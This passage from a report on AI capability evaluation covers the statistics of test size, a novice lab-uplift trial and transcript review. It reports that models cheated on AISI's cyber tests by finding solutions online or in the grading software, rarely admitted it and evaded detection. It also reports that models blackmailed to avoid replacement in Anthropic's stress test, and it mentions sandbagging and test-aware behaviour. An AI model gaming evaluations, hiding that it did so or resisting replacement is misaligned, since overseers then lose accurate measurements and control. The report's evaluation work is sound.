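| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Kaur concludes that tests of this size are adequate for common problems, but that developers need other kinds of evidence for very rare ones.

Proving that a model can do something takes far less evidence, because one success is enough once somebody has reproduced it and ruled out mistakes. Kaur ranks a clean result above "a single reproduced failure" when harm is common, but that ranking is about rates, so it does not contradict this. With 520 prompts, a rate of 1% would produce about five harmful answers and a rate of 0.5% two or three. Seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate, even though it proves that the model can produce such an answer.

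| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | One reproduced success, after ruling out cheating and help from the expert |
| The safeguard can fail | One confirmed failure |
| The model rarely does this | An upper limit on the rate, for stated prompts and conditions |
| The new model does this half as often as the old one | Rates for both models; if the old rate is 1%, about 3,700 prompts each |
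| The model cannot do this | More than clean trials, which only limit the rate; evaluators also need to show that their method finds the ability in a model that has it |
| People achieve more with the model | A comparison with people who do not have it |

Kaur's calculations depend on several assumptions, and the easiest to violate is that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 tasks that evaluators ran ten times each, and the model either always or never gives a dangerous answer to a given task. The evaluators then have only 30 independent results, and the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. Most tests fall between full independence and this extreme, so Kaur asks evaluators to report how strongly results on related prompts are correlated.

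The calculations also assume that the scoring rule is accurate. If an autograder misses 40% of dangerous answers, 300 clean results rule out only rates above about 1.7%, instead of 1%. The harm rates in the table are assumptions, because nobody has measured the true rates for most catastrophic risks. The table shows what a test could establish at each rate, but evaluators don't know which row applies to their model.

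Even a correct limit holds only for prompts like those tested, under the same conditions. In mid-2026 AISI reported that letting agents use more computing power changed their measured capability. A model that shows no dangerous capability in a short run may still show it for a user who can pay for a longer one.

Expert probing needs a different calculation because each question depends on the previous answer. Kaur counts an entire campaign as one trial, even if the expert asks a hundred questions. But a single campaign can be very informative. Suppose experts find a dangerous ability in 90% of the models that have it and wrongly report it in 10% of those that don't. A campaign that finds nothing is then nine times as likely with a harmless model as with a dangerous one. Evaluators would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to get equally strong evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%.

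The 90% detection rate is difficult to establish. Organisers need a positive control, which is a model they know has the ability, and experts who have not been told which model it is. If three separate campaigns all found the ability, the organisers could say with 95% confidence only that experts find it at least 37% of the time. If the rate were 37% and false reports stayed at 10%, a campaign that finds nothing would be only 1.4 times as likely with a harmless model as with one that has the ability. Kaur notes that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their methods detect the ability. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a carefully measured detection rate would be too optimistic.

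### Whether written scores carry over to the laboratory

A statistically sound test may still predict little about practical work. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that would otherwise be too difficult.

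The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five biology tasks. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

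Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In one of those tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

The trial doesn't show that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis designed afterwards, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Counting only finished tasks also misses partial progress. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, they found that on 21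 of them, the share of people who got through was larger with models than without.

The written results were much stronger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without. Amazon's study also found that expert-level answers do not always produce a measurable gain for the people who receive them. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions, which experts write in technical language, are too unlike the questions novices ask. A novice may not know what to ask next or may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching.

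Lack of practical skill does not explain all the failures, however. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with choosing the right materials from a list. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a suitable combination and method in their last attempt.

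The success rate for the practical part may therefore have been 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56), though nobody knows how the people with the wrong materials would have done with the right ones. The models often gave incorrect advice, which probably caused some of the failures that looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger gain.

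AISI had published what looks like a more worrying result in December 2025, from its own studies of novices.

| | Hong and colleagues | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Laboratory tasks | Writing protocols; separately, laboratory tasks |
| Participants | 153 | Not published |
| Comparison group | Internet only | Internet only for writing; none reported for laboratory tasks |
| Main finding | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without | 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol; novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model |
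| Did people who used the model more do better? | No clear link | Yes |

Much of the conflict comes from comparing different kinds of claim. AISI's figure of 4.7 is about writing a protocol, while Hong and colleagues measured whether people could carry out the work. AISI's statement that novices can succeed with a model is an existence proof, so it is compatible with the trial, in which four people with models and five without completed the core tasks.

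The findings on how much people used the models are harder to reconcile. In the trial, heavier users had 1.39 times the odds of success at growing cells, but the 95% interval of 0.71 to 2.73 means that heavier use could have hindered people or helped them a lot. The link AISI found between use and success may also arise because determined people ask more questions and are more likely to succeed anyway. To settle this, AISI would need to publish its sample sizes and the results of people who did the same laboratory tasks without a model.

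### Why evaluators have to read transcripts

Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the count of 56 because the participants had recorded in their notebooks which materials they used. For an AI agent, the equivalent record is the transcript, and evaluators need it to check that a successful run was fair. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, some models searched the internet for solutions or examined the testing software for the answer. All five models AISI studied attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%.

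Successful cheating can reverse the ranking of two models. If one model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly and 8 by cheating, it scores 48 and ranks above a model that solves 45 honestly. AISI found that asking the models about cheating was not a reliable way to detect it. They did not always admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

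AISI therefore tested a language model monitor on examples that people had found, then used it to search the transcripts. It treats the resulting rates as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases. Staff also read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation that AISI publishes, and as far as AISI knows, cheating has not inflated any of its published results. However, according to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

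The US institute, CAISI, searched its older transcripts and found that some models had obtained solutions they should not have had, and others had satisfied the automatic grader without properly doing the task. Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. Transluce, which develops a tool for analysing transcripts, found that one cybersecurity test lacked software packages that GPT-4o was trying to use. Adding them raised the model's score from 68.6% to 78%.

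Long runs are difficult to read in full because a single run can fill hundreds of pages. AISI's open-source tool Transect, released in October 2026, is meant to help people find the parts that matter. Evaluators first define the activities that interest them. The program extracts recorded facts, such as how much text the agent produced and when a person sent it a message, and a language model then labels what the agent was doing at each point. The results appear on a common timeline, where every label links to the passage it describes.

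Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a machine learning paper with help from other agents. The labelling model classified only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses and 56 as reflecting. A reader could not have got these counts from the finished paper. The labelling model labelled the outputs five times and gave 82% of them the same label each time. But Pilditch and colleagues stress that consistent labels can still be wrong, and that a missing label is weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

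The labelling model was also Claude Opus 4.7, so a blind spot in the model could have affected both the research and the labels. But even if it had recognised only a fifth of the outputs that formed hypotheses, the run would have contained only about ten. An expert could check for missed hypotheses by reading the early part of the run, where a researcher would normally develop ideas.

A team without time to read every transcript should start with successes on the hardest tasks, because only successes can inflate a score. It can then look at failures that ended abruptly, because a fault in the setup may have caused them. Transcripts are useful even when the scores are correct. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) points out that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how likely they are to misreport their progress or take disruptive actions.

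### How anecdotes mislead

Experts' observations can also be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research that casts doubt on whether red teaming can produce reliable and reproducible results. A test score may be right even when it conflicts with a vivid conversation an expert had with the model.

Vivid examples often come from unusual conditions. In one study, Anthropic's researchers created scenarios in which models used blackmail to avoid being replaced. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes one of the researchers, Lynch, on how the team closed off the model's other options until the harmful one seemed best. Lynch adds that the model could still have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, says the team made very clear that this was a stress test and not normal use. The study shows that models can blackmail, but someone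 who hears only about that result may think they do it often.

Selective reporting can make an ordinary result look remarkable. In Active Site's trial, four people completed the core tasks with a model and five did so without one. A journalist who met only the first four would have had a striking story and might never have learned of the other five. People can also change the meaning of an accurate statistic when they retell it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* says that models make non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol, but AISI had reported an odds ratio. If 20% of people with only the internet could write one, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% could with a model, which is 2.7 times as many people.

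Experts also apply different standards, as when Anthropic's chemists rated the same model's help 3, 3 and 0. A formal test can at least apply one standard to every model, and it can show experts that their expectations were wrong. Before the results of Active Site's trial, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high, and the large gain the forecasters expected from the model did not appear. Advisers had also thought growing cells would be hard to learn without a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

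The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's results. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts, which may explain some of the agreement.

### A checking procedure

Either the experts or the test can be wrong, so evaluators should regularly compare experts' rankings of models with the test scores. They can recruit experts who had no part in writing the test and have each one question the same five models, in a different order, for the same number of hours. The experts don't know the models' names or scores. They then rank the models by how well each would help a beginner with a failed procedure. The evaluators need to write down this criterion beforehand, because an expert who ranks the models by general knowledge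 may produce a different ranking.

In the chemist's case, the comparison might look like this:

| Model | Test score out of 80 | Rank by score | Experts' rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 1 | 2 |
| New model | 52 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 41 | 3 | 1 |
| Old model | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 24 | 5 | 5 |

Five models form ten pairs, and the experts agree with the test on eight of them. Random rankings would agree on eight or more pairs about 12% of the time, so the result supports the test only modestly. To investigate the disagreement about B, the evaluators have experts question A, B and the new model again, using procedures that none of the models has seen. The evaluators also read the test transcripts and choose a repair based on what they find.

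| Finding | Repair |
|---|---|
| B asks beginners for missing details, and the rubric gives no credit for this | Revise the rubric and regrade every model |
| A and the new model found some of the answers online | Remove those runs, block access and test again |
| The autograder was too lenient with A and the new model | Have experts regrade a sample, then correct the grading |
| The tasks came from prompts that suited A | Write new tasks from a wider range of procedures |
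| B only sounds more confident, and its advice is no better | Keep the test and tell the experts |

Evaluators should decide in advance how much disagreement between experts and test scores justifies changing the test. They might require two experts to independently rank the same pair of models in the opposite order from the scores. Without a rule set in advance, evaluators could keep adjusting the test until it matched the experts' preferences, and they could no longer use it to correct the experts' mistakes.

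The same review is a good time to retire saturated tasks. If all five models get full marks on 10 of the 40 tasks, those tasks add 20 points to every score without affecting the ranking. Before removing them, evaluators should read some transcripts to make sure the models solved the tasks honestly. They should also run both versions of the test on at least two models to link the new scores to the old ones. The retired tasks are still useful for checking the setup. If a leading model fails a task that all its predecessors solved, evaluators should look for a software fault, a refusal or deliberate underperformance before concluding that the model is less capable.
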